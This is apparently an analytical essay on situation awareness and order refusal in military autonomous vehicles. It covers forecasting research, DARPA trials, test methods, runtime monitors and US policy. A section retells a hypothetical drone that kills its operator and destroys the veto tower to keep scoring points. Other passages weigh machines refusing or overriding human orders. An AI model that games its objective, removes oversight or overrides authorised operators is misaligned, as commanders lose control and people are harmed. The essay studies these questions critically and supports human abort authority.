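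This would help a truck that meets something its designers never listed, but it infers physical properties from appearance, and a dry crust over deep mud looks like firm earth. *PIVOT* (2026), which describes another off-road system built on a vision-language model, says that the lack of physical validation limits the use of such predictions where safety is critical. Snow, soft ground and new vegetation can all change whether a vehicle can pass. Adding training data is only a partial remedy. *Visual Prompt Based Reasoning for Offroad Mapping using Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that off-road terrain is so diverse that gaps in the data can stop a model from generalising. In war, someone may also have altered the terrain to deceive, and visual reasoning cannot find a buried mine that leaves no visible trace.

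### Projection: where the other traffic will be

The prototypes that follow Endsley's third level most explicitly come from civil aviation. McAree and Chen (2012), in *Artificial situation awareness for increased autonomy of unmanned aerial systems*, aimed to predict the paths of other aircraft heading for the same airfield as an unmanned aircraft. Many small airfields have no controller to keep aircraft apart, so pilots fly a roughly rectangular circuit and watch out for one another. The unmanned aircraft would get the others' positions from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast where they are.

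McAree and Chen deal separately with two sources of uncertainty. The first is that pilots do not follow the expected path exactly. McAree and Chen represent this by measuring position along and across the path, in coordinates that curve with it, so the region where the aircraft might be bends around each corner. The second is the timing of each change of manoeuvre, since a pilot may, for example, start a turn early or late.

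*Autonomous Terminal Area Operations for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (McAree, 2013), a doctoral thesis that the defence company BAE Systems helped to fund, gives detailed results for this approach. In its main test of projection, simulated light aircraft flew at 50 metres a second, with standard deviations of 2 metres a second in speed, 2 degrees in heading and 200 metres in the point where each turn began. A heading error of 2 degrees puts an aircraft 140 metres to one side after 4 kilometres.

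The full system first estimates which leg of the circuit an aircraft is on. This is comprehension, and it makes projection possible, because the rules of the circuit largely determine which leg comes next. McAree then tested forecasts from 30 to 140 seconds ahead against 1,000 simulated flights. Extending the current course in a straight line worked well up to the first turn, 82 seconds ahead, and poorly after it. The full method kept its error below 10 per cent throughout. (The figure measures the mismatch between two probability distributions, so it does not mean that positions were 10 per cent wrong.)

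The forecasting software and the simulated pilots used the same figures for speed, heading and turning, so the test shows that the mathematics reproduces the model, but not that real pilots behave like it. When McAree changed the speed and heading figures by 10 per cent, the average error rose by less than one percentage point, which suggests that small mistakes in these figures have little effect on the forecasts.

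McAree then had a simulated unmanned aircraft join the circuit 100 times while another aircraft was in it, aiming to keep them at least 50 metres apart. The unmanned aircraft went in ahead of the other 61 times and behind it 39 times, and in some runs of both kinds the two came closer than 50 metres. When the unmanned aircraft was ahead, this happened because the simulated traffic did not give way as real pilots should, and McAree treats those runs as anomalies. When it was behind, it sometimes could not slow down enough, and the test area was too small for it to circle. He writes that in a complete system those cases would count as emergencies, and the aircraft would refer the decision to its operator or to a separate collision-avoidance system.

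McAree's conclusion that the system is as safe as a human pilot goes beyond the evidence. The 100 runs included no human pilots for comparison, and drivers and pilots often survive by allowing for others who do not give way. He also had not tested the system in real flight, because the radio link to the small test aircraft was too unreliable.

### Predicting when instead of where

McAree, Aitken and Veres (2017), in *Towards artificial situation awareness by autonomous vehicles*, simplified the problem by predicting when another vehicle will finish one manoeuvre and begin the next. A car approaching a roundabout, for example, needs to predict when another car will be in its way, not the future coordinates of every other car. The paper's predictions use an "uncertain mental model", a list of expected manoeuvres with a mean and a standard deviation for each speed, distance and rate of turn.

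If a vehicle must cover a distance *d* at a speed *v*, with standard deviations σ*d* and σ*v*, its travel time has a mean of *d*/*v* and a variance of approximately

(σ*v* · *d*/*v*²)² + (σ*d*/*v*)².

The approximation works when σ*v* is small compared with *v*. In the paper's example, an oncoming car is 50 metres from the roundabout and travelling at 15 metres a second, with standard deviations of 0.25 metres and 1 metre a second. It should arrive after 3.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.22 seconds. Once the times for its turns are added, the car will probably be in the way from 5.0 to 10.2 seconds from now. Allowing a 1 per cent chance of error at each end widens that period to 4.5 to 10.9 seconds.

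The same formula applies to the two people with jerrycans. Suppose they are 12 metres from the road, which is 6 metres wide, and walk at 1.5 metres a second with a standard deviation of 0.15. They should step onto the road after 8 seconds, give or take 0.8, and leave it after 12 seconds, give or take 1.2. With the same 1 per cent margins, the truck should stay away from the crossing between 6.1 and 14.8 seconds from now. A truck 100 metres away at 10 metres a second would arrive after 10 seconds, in the middle of that period. If it slows to 6.7 metres a second, it will arrive just after the period ends.

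Small errors of direction build up over time. If a pilot turns 5 degrees too little and then flies 2 kilometres, a later leg of the circuit becomes 174 metres longer. McAree and colleagues include the effects of such errors when predicting the timing of later manoeuvres. For an airfield circuit with 12 stages, their predictions closely matched 10,000 simulated flights. An ordinary laptop processor took 0.015 seconds to predict about 400 seconds ahead. Per second of forecast, this is about 5,600 times as fast as the earlier method, so a vehicle could track many others at once on a modest computer.

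The speed comes from assuming that the software already has the right list of manoeuvres. If the oncoming car is not signalling, it will probably go straight on, but the driver may have forgotten to signal. The forecast then has two possible outcomes, and McAree and colleagues say that vehicles should learn the probability of each from observed behaviour. They describe this problem but do not test a solution. For the truck, predicting whether the people will cross at all is probably harder than predicting when.

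### What carries over from the airfield

These are civil systems, but their method of accounting for uncertainty applies well to military vehicles, which also have to distinguish uncertainty about exactly how someone will follow a path from uncertainty about which path they will take. Better sensors reduce only the first kind. A forecast of timing also lets the truck slow down, for example by a third, rather than only stop or drive on.

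The sources of information carry over less well to military use. An enemy vehicle will not broadcast its position, or may broadcast a false one, and refugees on a road follow no published circuit. In addition, the 2012 to 2017 prototypes rely mainly on normal distributions, under which an error of more than four standard deviations should happen about once in 16,000 forecasts. Records of real flights show that large departures from a straight-line forecast happen more often than such distributions predict, even though airline pilots are not trying to be unpredictable, as a soldier avoiding detection would be.

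### Vehicles in the field

Military demonstrations have done more in real-world conditions but produced fewer published measurements. The largest recent effort on off-road driving was RACER, a programme begun in 2021 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It aimed to produce software that could drive any suitably equipped ground vehicle across rough country without GPS or a premade map. Driving without GPS also removes the danger of false satellite signals.

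In one three-week experiment, a dozen vehicles made more than 55 autonomous runs, covering 246 miles in 24.6 hours and reaching speeds of about 25 miles an hour (Executive Gov, 2023). Their average speed was 10 miles an hour. DARPA's programme manager said the teams had reduced the number of times people had to interact with the vehicles, but the actual number would be more informative.

DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes two later trials with soldiers. In October 2025, Army engineers at Fort Hood in Texas used a heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November 2025, a reconnaissance unit used smaller vehicles for long-range scouting in a live exercise against other troops. DARPA compares the software to a driver who expects the road to continue beyond the crest of a hill but slows down on seeing traffic cones and an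 awkwardly parked car. The comparison describes projection, with caution when evidence is missing or ambiguous. DARPA gives no rate of errors or interventions, and part of the article encourages private investment in the technology.

A test on 15 October 2026 dealt more directly with when a vehicle should request human input. Four autonomous ground vehicles searched for simulated enemies at Fort Knox, Kentucky. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), an operator who had received satellite images of a simulated threat sent the vehicles to investigate. The lead vehicle identified a possible target, stopped and waited for instructions. Two others moved up to cover it, and a human then fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also reports that a human operator must approve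 any engagement.

The lead vehicle successfully stopped to request guidance. But a vehicle that must always stop when it detects a possible target does not have to judge whether asking is worthwhile. One successful run also cannot show how often the software would miss a real target or stop for a harmless object such as a tractor. DARPA planned another test in December to get soldiers' opinions, and mentions carrying food and ammunition as a possible later use.

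The Army is testing driverless supply vehicles under much easier conditions. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) reports on a competition with up to $30 million in prizes, in which five companies hope to replace some of the Defense Department's more than 150,000 cars, vans and trucks for ordinary transport. At Fort Benning in Georgia, people drive the vehicles along pre-approved routes to collect data for maps before the self-driving trials begin. This is a sensible way to start because it limits how much the vehicles must comprehend, but success on those routes would be weak evidence that they could operate in a village near the front.

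### Questioning a frozen machine

A safety requirement needs a test that a vehicle can fail. For people, the best-known test of awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While a person performs a task in a simulator, the experimenters freeze the simulation at a random moment, blank the displays and ask questions at all three levels of situation awareness. They might ask a truck driver how many people were near the road, whether any of them was likely to cross, and where the nearest one would be in three seconds. The experimenters then compare the answers with the simulator's record. Repeating this over many pauses and drivers gives a score that does not depend on whether anyone crashed.

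*Quantifying situation awareness for small unmanned aircraft* (McAree, Aitken and Veres, 2018) argues that methods developed for human operators do not transfer readily to machines. According to the paper, these methods assess individuals qualitatively and produce numbers only when a whole population is analysed, whereas a machine requires a quantitative assessment from the start. Freezing the simulation transfers rather well, though. Testers can stop a simulated truck at any moment, copy its memory and compare every entry with the simulated world. They can count how many of the people within 100 metres the truck has registered, record what the software predicts each person will do, then run the simulation for three more seconds and measure the error. They can also check the software's calibration, on which the truck's decision depended. A pause doesn't distract a machine or give it a hint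 about what matters, so testers can test the software at every step of a million simulated journeys.

The method is simplest when the software keeps an explicit list of objects. Some learned systems convert camera images to steering commands without one. Testers can train a second program to extract people's positions from such a system's internal activity, but the system itself may never use that information.

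Testers can check whether the truck uses its stored information by changing that information and observing how the truck behaves. If they delete the pedestrian from its memory and it still slows down, something else is causing it to slow, perhaps the water tap. If the pedestrian is stored correctly and the truck does not slow, it is aware of the pedestrian but that awareness does not affect its decision. An ordinary road test could not distinguish these two faults from a failure to detect the person.

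### Splitting awareness between operator and vehicle

McAree and colleagues' 2018 paper offers a different measure, which covers the operator and the vehicle together. The paper is about how much awareness is lost when small civil drones, which mostly fly within sight of their operator, fly out of sight.

The paper starts by listing what the drone system needs to be aware of: its own condition, its position, the air around it and the ground below. The system as a whole is aware if each element is known to at least one of the drone, the pilot or an observer. If satellite navigation fails while the drone is in sight, the drone no longer knows its position, but the pilot can still see where it is.

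When the drone is out of sight, the pilot's information about its position is a copy of the drone's own, sent over the radio link. If satellite navigation fails, both lose it. This list is therefore misleading for flights out of sight, because the pilot appears to be a backup source for every element.

To capture this dependence, McAree and colleagues calculate the probability of losing each element. For an element *E*, let *v* be the probability that the vehicle loses it and *c* the probability that the link is down. Let *h*₁ be the probability that the human loses it when the vehicle has it and the link works, and *h*₀ the probability that the human loses it without a link. Then

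P(loss of *E*) = *v* + (1 − *v*)[*h*₁(1 − *c*) + *h*₀*c*].

For position, they assume *v* and *c* are both 0.001, in the case of *v* mostly because satellite navigation is sometimes unavailable. With a working link, *h*₁ is one in a million. If the drone is in sight, *h*₀ is 0.001, since a skilled pilot can judge its position by eye, and the total is about 0.001. If it is out of sight, the pilot has no other source, so *h*₀ is 1 and the total doubles to about 0.002.

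The table gives losses per 10,000 for the three elements in their example. The last column applies their formula to a case they recommend but do not calculate, in which the drone has a second radio link that fails independently of the first.

| Element | In sight | Out of sight, one link | Out of sight, two independent links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's own condition | 7.6 | 17 | 7.1 |
| Position | 10 | 20 | 10 |
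| Other air traffic | 0.02 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Upper limit for all three | 17.6 | 47 | 17.1 |

A loss of awareness is about 2.67 times as likely when flying out of sight with one radio link as when flying within sight. (McAree and colleagues call this a 267 per cent increase, but it is a 167 per cent increase.) A second link removes the difference. Civil operators would welcome this result, but military operators should distrust it because a jammer that blocks one link may well block the other at the same time.

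All the probabilities are assumptions chosen as "representative", and the paper gives no period for them, such as an hour or a flight. It also does not define adequate awareness, although it suggests, as an example, a position accurate to within 5 metres sideways and 20 feet in height. The paper is valuable because it makes designers ask where each party's information comes from.

The formula has a deeper problem as a test of machine awareness. Under the opening list, the system is aware if either party has the information, but under the formula, it loses awareness if either party lacks it. A truck with a perfect picture of the road but a dead radio link therefore counts as a system that has lost awareness, even though the truck's own awareness is supposed to help when the link fails.

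A better rule for an unmanned truck would depend on whether the party in control at that moment has the information. In the drone example, if the drone takes control whenever the link fails, applying this rule to air traffic gives a loss of about 0.02 per 10,000 out of sight, instead of 10. The improvement depends entirely on the assumed one-in-a-million failure rate of the drone's traffic receiver. If the drone lost track of the traffic one time in ten, the pilot would too, even with a working link, and a second radio would not help.

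### What testers look for inside the loop

The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook is the most detailed official account of how to test such systems, though it is advisory. It divides a vehicle's behaviour into the four stages of the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop. Observing covers the sensors and the processing of their signals. To orient, the system interprets those signals using its stored model of the world and its mission settings. It then chooses an action and carries it out. Observing and orienting roughly match perception and comprehension, but projection has no stage of its own, so a tester who followed the four stages could overlook it.

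The Department of Defense wants testers to evaluate every stage and the connections between stages. Delay, noise or a badly calibrated sensor at one stage can grow into a serious problem at another. A vehicle can fail even though each component works when tested alone, particularly if those tests used ideal data. Suppose the truck's forecasting program scores well when it is given every pedestrian's exact position. On the road, it will get positions that jump by half a metre from one moment to the next, and it may forecast that a person standing still is about to run.

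The guidebook recommends finding the cause of such failures with *cognitive instrumentation*, which is recording tools built into the vehicle that capture its sensor readings, its internal picture of the surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Testers can then change the conditions and see how the vehicle responds. This is similar to a continuous SAGAT for machines. It could show whether a truck drove at a child because of a dirty lens, a coding error, a poor algorithm or too few children in the training data, each of which needs a different repair. The Department of Defense warns that the recordings may be too large to analyse easily, that they may still not explain what a learned component did, and that resources for this work are currently lacking.

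In *runtime assurance*, simple, predictable software monitors the autonomous software throughout the journey and can take over to bring the vehicle to a safe condition. A deterministic checkpoint, by contrast, approves a plan before the vehicle acts on it. Runtime assurance lets testers try riskier situations without wrecking the vehicle, and it can contain a fault in software that nobody fully understands.

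The guidebook describes setting the safety boundary as a significant challenge. Even for a simple brake, the right boundary depends on the ground. A truck travelling at 10 metres a second that takes half a second to react and then slows at 4 metres per second squared needs 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres to stop, so the monitor could brake for any solid object at that distance. On wet mud, where the truck might slow at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 30 metres. The monitor therefore needs information about the ground, which makes it partly dependent on the awareness it is meant to back up. A monitor that always assumed mud would be safer but would stop the truck much more often.

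Runtime assurance also makes test results harder to interpret. If the monitor had to take control 40 times on the way to the post, the truck's main software had poor awareness, even though the truck arrived safely. Testers should report the monitor's interventions as well as whether the truck arrived.

### What a passed test is worth

The requirement has to be written before testing can begin. The Department of Defense finds that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. Its example is a robot arm that must not touch any objects but must also pick up a tool. A usable requirement for pedestrians might call for the truck to detect 99.9 per cent of people within 80 metres of the road ahead, in daylight and moderate dust. It might also require the truck to predict their positions three seconds ahead to within 1 metre in 95 per cent of cases,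 and to report within a second when a sensor no longer works well enough for either task.

The guidebook suggests taking such figures from human performance where standards exist, but often they may not. If nobody has measured how many people a trained driver misses in dust, requiring the truck to be "as good as a human" is as vague as requiring it to be "aware". Freezing the same simulated scenes for drivers and for the truck's software would provide a fair comparison.

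A pass then supports a fairly narrow conclusion about how often the vehicle fails in conditions like those of the test. If a truck makes *n* independent crossings without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 crossings would take about 30,000 crossings without a failure, or more than four years at 20 crossings a day. By the same rule, even if nobody had intervened during RACER's 246 miles, testers could conclude only that the rate was below about one intervention in 82 miles.

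Testers can run large numbers of tests in simulation, but they cannot cover every condition. The guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemies and friendly forces could easily combine into billions or trillions of different conditions. At a million simulated tests a day, a trillion would take about 2,700 years. Testers therefore have to choose a sample, and search especially hard near the limits of what the vehicle can do. How a learned component performs between the tested points remains uncertain, since there may be no physical law from which to predict it. A simulator also contains only the hazards that its designers put in, so if they include no weak bridges, the truck can score perfectly on a million simulated villages without being tested on one.

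A successful test result also does not stay valid indefinitely. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle designed for well-marked American roads that the military later needs in Britain, where traffic drives on the other side. The department describes test results as only a snapshot for software that keeps learning in service. Retraining raises the same problem. According to DARPA, engineers can now retrain RACER's perception software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. This helps soldiers who have to move quickly, but 30,000 successful crossings with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one, and nobody can repeat them in a day on real roads.

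## The argument over machines that refuse orders

Even when a truck has good situation awareness, its designers must decide what it should do if what it perceives on the road conflicts with its orders. Some researchers want military machines to be able to refuse orders, and a few would let them take a different action from the one the commander ordered. US safety guidance provides for a narrow kind of refusal but rules out letting a machine override a human in control.

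### Better information, no link or a bad order

A machine on the spot may have newer or better information than a distant commander. The truck, for example, is acting on an order given at dawn when it meets the families at noon, and if the link is down, it cannot report them. An order may also be wrong from the start. The unmanned aircraft that accelerated towards 130 knots on the ground was following a mistaken plan, and refusing to follow it could have saved the aircraft.

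In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that an armed robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. He also thought such robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself and does not act out of fear or revenge.

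These arguments support different designs. If the commander's facts are out of date, the truck only has to stop, send a picture and obey if the commander renews the order. That design is useless against a deliberately unlawful order, because the commander will renew it. Only a refusal that the commander cannot cancel would prevent the crime, but such a refusal would give the final decision to whoever wrote the software.

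### The ethical governor

Arkin designed the *ethical governor*, software that sits between the program proposing an action and the weapon that would carry it out. He named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine from running too fast.

Suppose an armed vehicle escorts the supply truck, and its software proposes firing at a pickup with a mounted machine gun, parked beside the village mosque. The governor works through four steps:

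1. It converts sensor readings and mission data into statements it can check, such as "the target carries a weapon" and "the target is beside a religious building".
2. It compares these with prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the shot.
3. It looks for at least one obligation, such as a mission order to engage armed vehicles in that area. Without one, the weapon stays locked even if nothing forbids the shot.
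4. It estimates the harm to bystanders and buildings, and tries other weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions. If every option would do disproportionate harm, it withholds fire.

The governor can therefore block a shot but never start one. A human can overrule it in either direction. Cancelling a shot is simple, but to fire one the governor has blocked, an operator must first see which constraint forbids it and accept responsibility for overriding that constraint. This makes the governor much better at catching mistakes than at preventing deliberate crimes, although the record it leaves might deter some people.

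Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in simulation. One scenario was based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when a drone's camera showed Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery and American forces held their fire. The simulated aircraft also held its fire, because its constraints protected cemeteries. The logic works when the facts are right, but the hardest part on a real battlefield is the first step, which depends entirely on the machine's situation awareness. If the software classifies mourners as a military formation, the later steps will rely on false information, even if they apply the rules correctly.

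The defence company BAE Systems describes a similar structure in *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026). In its imagined scenario, a team of drones finds a target, plans the strike and then stops, because only a human may decide to attack. A layer of fixed rules checks every action against the rules of engagement, human authorisation and geographical limits. The company sells autonomous systems and reports no test of the design. The drones stop because they have reached the limit of their authority, which a simple rule can detect, whereas the truck would have to recognise that a permitted action had become dangerous.

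### Reasons for saying no

A commander who gets a bare refusal can't tell whether the truck has detected a child or has a broken axle. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015), Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University set out conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an instruction. Each failed condition gives it a different reason to report. Applied to the truck, they are:

1. Knowledge: does the truck's software include a way of doing this?
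2. Capacity: is the truck physically able to do it?
3. Priority and timing: can it do this now, given its other tasks?
4. Role and obligation: does this person have the authority to give the order?
5. Permissibility: would obeying break a rule or cause harm?

In one demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot to walk forward off the edge of a table. The robot refused and explained that there was no support ahead. When the person promised to catch it, it walked. In another demonstration, the robot refused to switch off its obstacle detection because the speaker lacked the authority to order this.

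The promise to catch the robot shows why a machine that refuses an order must be able to reconsider when it gets new information. A truck that stops at a line of stones should be able to accept a message that engineers have cleared the mines. But the robot could not check the promise, and an enemy with a captured radio could send the truck the same message. The fourth condition therefore matters for information as well as for orders.

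*AI Rebel Agents* (2018), written by Alexandra Coman and David Aha at the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes a *rebel agent* as one that can oppose the goals or plans that others assign to it, or the behaviour of other agents. Coman and Aha divide rebellion into four stages: the lead-up, the deliberation over whether to rebel, the act itself, and the aftermath, when trust may need repair. They distinguish open rebellion from unexpressed rebellion. They also distinguish inward rebellion, in which an agent declines to change its own behaviour, from outward rebellion, in which it opposes what someone else is doing.

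These distinctions are useful because some kinds of rebellion are much more dangerous than others. A truck that stops and reports its reason is rebelling openly and inwardly. If it quietly drove slower than ordered, the commander would be wrong about when the water would arrive. If it parked across the road to stop another unit's convoy, it would be interfering with people who had given it no authority over them. Coman and Aha recognise that an agent could justify its rebellion deceptively, which is a good reason for a military requirement to allow only the open, inward kind.

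Reuth Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that most AI systems designed to cooperate with people are too rigidly obedient. It sets out a scale of machine agency and considers what disobedience would mean at each level. The term "intelligent disobedience" comes from the training of guide dogs, which learn to ignore a command to step into traffic. The comparison suits a remote operator well, because a blind handler chooses the destination but cannot see an oncoming car, just as the truck's commander chooses the post but cannot see the road. The dog refuses one step and does not pick a new destination. However, people don't usually try to trick a guide dog into stopping, as an enemy might with the truck, and the handler can find out within seconds whether there was a car.

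### What the US precepts require

The Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide for unmanned systems includes a procedure for refusing commands. It recommends that a system fulfil "valid commands only from the control entity". If a command is invalid, the system should recognise this, not perform it, report it, and revert to a predefined action such as a fail-safe or doing nothing.

"Valid" commands here are only those that the system is allowed or able to perform in its current mode, and the system cannot violate predefined sets of rules. An order to take the village road is not invalid merely because the commander would regret it. But if the designers include a rule against driving faster than walking pace within 5 metres of a detected person, an order that breaks the rule is invalid, and the truck should refuse it. The truck uses its situation awareness to determine whether the rule, which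 humans set beforehand, applies.

Another precept limits refusal. Programme offices should ensure that a system "does not allow subversion of an authorized human command or control". According to the explanation, there should be "no circumstance where the UxS [unmanned system] overrides human control" or a human's request to regain control. Operators should also be able to abort the mission through a function separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command path, so that the software cannot block it.

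The draft that Alex presented in 2018 used firmer language:

| Subject | 2018 draft | 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Human authority | Design must not allow "subversion of human command or control" | Neither design nor operation should allow subversion of "an authorized" human command or control |
| Valid commands | The system "shall" fulfil only valid ones | The system "should" do so |
| Taking control | On noticing unsafe behaviour, the operator "shall take full control" | The operator should be able to, "as appropriate and feasible" |
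| Aborting | The operator "must have the ability" | The operator should have it, "if appropriate and feasible" |

The word "authorized" improves the precept, because without it a system that resisted an enemy hacker could seem to break the rule. The phrases about feasibility allow for the fact that a human cannot take control when the communications link is dead.

Together, the precepts let the truck refuse to drive itself towards the families, but require it to yield if an authorised operator then takes manual control. The Department of Defense supports this with an example in which the system "has less situational awareness than the human operator", so the operator can use it better. Arguments for refusal start from cases where the system has more. Both situations occur, and often neither the operator nor the system can determine which of them is better informed. The department's other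 reason is that a system's goals may diverge from its commander's, and it is "completely unknown" whether designers can achieve full autonomy while preventing this. If they can't, a human has to be able to take over even from a machine that is usually better informed.

### Directive 3000.09 in late 2026

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. Its central requirement, carried over from 2012, is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define one level for every weapon. When the Pentagon released the revision, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023), and explained that it prohibits no particular weapon system.

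The directive aims to reduce failures that lead to unintended engagements. It deals with unlawful engagements that a commander intends by placing duties on people. The text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. It also requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions. A weapon must end an engagement when it cannot stay within its commander's intentions, but the purpose of that rule is to carry out those intentions. The directive therefore offers little support for a machine that refuses an order its commander has understood and confirmed.

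The White House ordered the update on 5 June 2026 and set a deadline of 3 September, but no update appears to be public yet. CSIS notes that the presidential memorandum also requires annual reviews after that. The memorandum's stated aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over force. Congress may also intervene. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes draft rules in a Senate defence bill and a sparer House version that directs the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues. Final passage of the Senate draft was uncertain.

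None of these proposals, as reported, is mainly about refusal. But shorter testing would probably hurt a refusal function more than most others, because refusal has to work in rare situations that a brief trial is unlikely to include.

### Responsibility, deception and predictability

If the truck refuses to go and the people at the post run out of water, someone must be held responsible, even though the commander gave a reasonable order and the operator did nothing wrong. In its 2025 test guidebook, the Department of Defense acknowledges that systems acting without human control shift responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. That may be fair when a brake is faulty, but it is more awkward when the refusal depends on whether the need for water outweighs the danger on the road, a judgement armies normally leave to commanders.

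*Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013) surveyed US military plans and found concern over where an autonomous system would fit in the chain of command, who could command it, and whether it could give commands itself. A truck that refuses an order has some of the same effect as one that gives orders, because if it stops in a narrow street, everyone behind it has to stop too.

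An enemy could also trigger refusals by staging scenes, such as placing cardboard figures by the roadside. Similar tricks can fool soldiers who obey the law, so the objection counts against the machine only if it is easier to fool than they are. It may well be, since an enemy who captures one truck can experiment on it for months and then use what works against all the others.

But refusal also gives some protection against an enemy. The 2021 guide includes among its dangers someone taking over an unmanned boat and ordering it to collide with its host ship. A boat with a firm rule against ramming friendly ships could refuse, even if the order carried the right codes. The same rule would also block an authorised operator who had a good reason to make contact, perhaps to push a drifting vessel clear of a mine. Designers can't fully protect a machine against unauthorised commanders without making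 it less obedient to its legitimate operators.

A unit planning an attack needs to count on its ammunition arriving, and a truck that might refuse is less dependable than one that always obeys. Human drivers sometimes refuse too, but they do not all refuse at once. If each of 20 drivers had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly turning back, an average of 19 loads would arrive. If 20 trucks ran the same software, and it had a 5 per cent chance each day of mistaking dust for smoke and turning them all back, the average would be the same, but on one day in 20 nothing would arrive. Fixed, published rules for refusal would help commanders plan, but they would also help the enemy.

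### The drone that turned on its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference a story that he later called a thought experiment. In it, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes vetoed a strike, which lost it points, so the drone killed the operator. After being trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes. The story spread quickly as a report of a real simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the Air Force had never run the experiment.

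It is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, but the reasoning can be checked with invented numbers. Suppose there are 20 sites worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes four strikes. The drone scores 160 if it obeys and 200 if nobody can veto it, so it gains 40 points by preventing vetoes. A penalty of 100 points for harming the operator would outweigh that gain, but the drone would still gain 40 by destroying the tower instead. Giving the drone 10 points for each veto it obeys would remove the incentive, at least in this simple version.

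The drone in the story also has excellent situation awareness, because it has to connect the operator and the tower with the vetoes and project what would happen without them. A cruder machine could not do this. Better awareness makes a machine safer only if its goals are sound, which is a strong reason to keep the abort function out of the software's reach. The Department of Defense had already named "perverse instantiation", in which a system fulfils the letter of its goal in a harmful way, as a challenge for designers in its 2021 guide.

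### Refusing towards less force

A sensible compromise is to let a machine refuse an order if that means less force, but never let it use more force than a human has authorised. Arkin's governor follows this rule when it acts on its own, but Hamilton's hypothetical drone would break it. One reason for the rule is that a commander can usually repeat an order that the machine wrongly refused, while a shot is irreversible. Another is that an enemy who corrupted the refusal function could use it to stop a weapon but not to aim it.

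The rule has to refer to the direction of force, because refusal is not always the gentler choice. A gun that refuses an order to cease fire uses more force than its commander wants. Four cases show where the rule gives a clear answer and where it doesn't:

| Order | What the machine does instead | Does the rule allow it? | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on a pickup | Holds fire after detecting children beside it | Yes | The pickup's crew attacks |
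| Cease fire | Keeps firing to protect a patrol | No | The patrol loses its cover |
| Shoot down an approaching aircraft | Holds fire because it may be an airliner | Yes | The aircraft attacks the ship |
| Carry a casualty along a road | Stops because people may be ahead | No force involved | The casualty dies |

The aircraft is the hardest case for anyone who thinks restraint is always safe. Suppose the software estimates a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft is an attacker, which would kill 40 sailors on average, and a 10 per cent chance that it is an airliner carrying 150 people. Holding fire would then lead to 36 deaths on average, and firing to 15. The rule still permits the machine to refuse to fire. One can respectably defend the refusal by giving special weight to not killing civilians, or by doubting the 90 per cent estimate, but the sailors' lives still have to be counted.

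Commanders can deal with some of these cases in advance. The 2021 guide allows controlling software to consent to firing a weapon if an operator has set or verified the criteria, although it treats a human decision as preferable. Breaking Defense reported that, under the 2023 directive, some operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles need no senior review if they target equipment and not people. If a commander has authorised the escort vehicle to shoot down attacking drones, it is acting under orders when it fires and is not overriding anyone.

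Unforeseen cases remain a problem. Suppose the escort has authority only against drones, its link is down, and a gunman opens fire on the patrol beside it. The rule forbids the escort to shoot, even if soldiers die. In the same guide, the Department of Defense wants unmanned systems under hostile fire to put defending personnel ahead of their own survival, and the escort could still do this by driving between the gunman and the patrol. Keeping the rule despite the possible deaths is probably right for now. A machine that could exceed its authority to save the patrol could also exceed it after mistaking a farmer with a shovel for a gunman, and testers cannot show how well it would tell them apart in situations that nobody has imagined.

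The compromise gives very little guidance for the unarmed truck, because stopping, turning back and driving on all use no weapon, and any of them may kill someone. Designers could replace "less force" with "less harm", but the simple rule would then become another calculation based on disputed values for each outcome.

### Command by intent

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious proposal, which accepts that machines will sometimes depart from the details of an order. In *Meaningful Human Command*, they seek to replace the popular idea of "meaningful human control", under which a human supervises a system and can intervene in its actions. They argue that this control requires a communications link that enemies can attack and slows the machine down. They propose instead to use *mission command*, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of a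 mission and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. The machine would work within the commander's intent, encoded in a form it can process.

They illustrate this with a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital:

1. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered track and gives concealment priority over speed.
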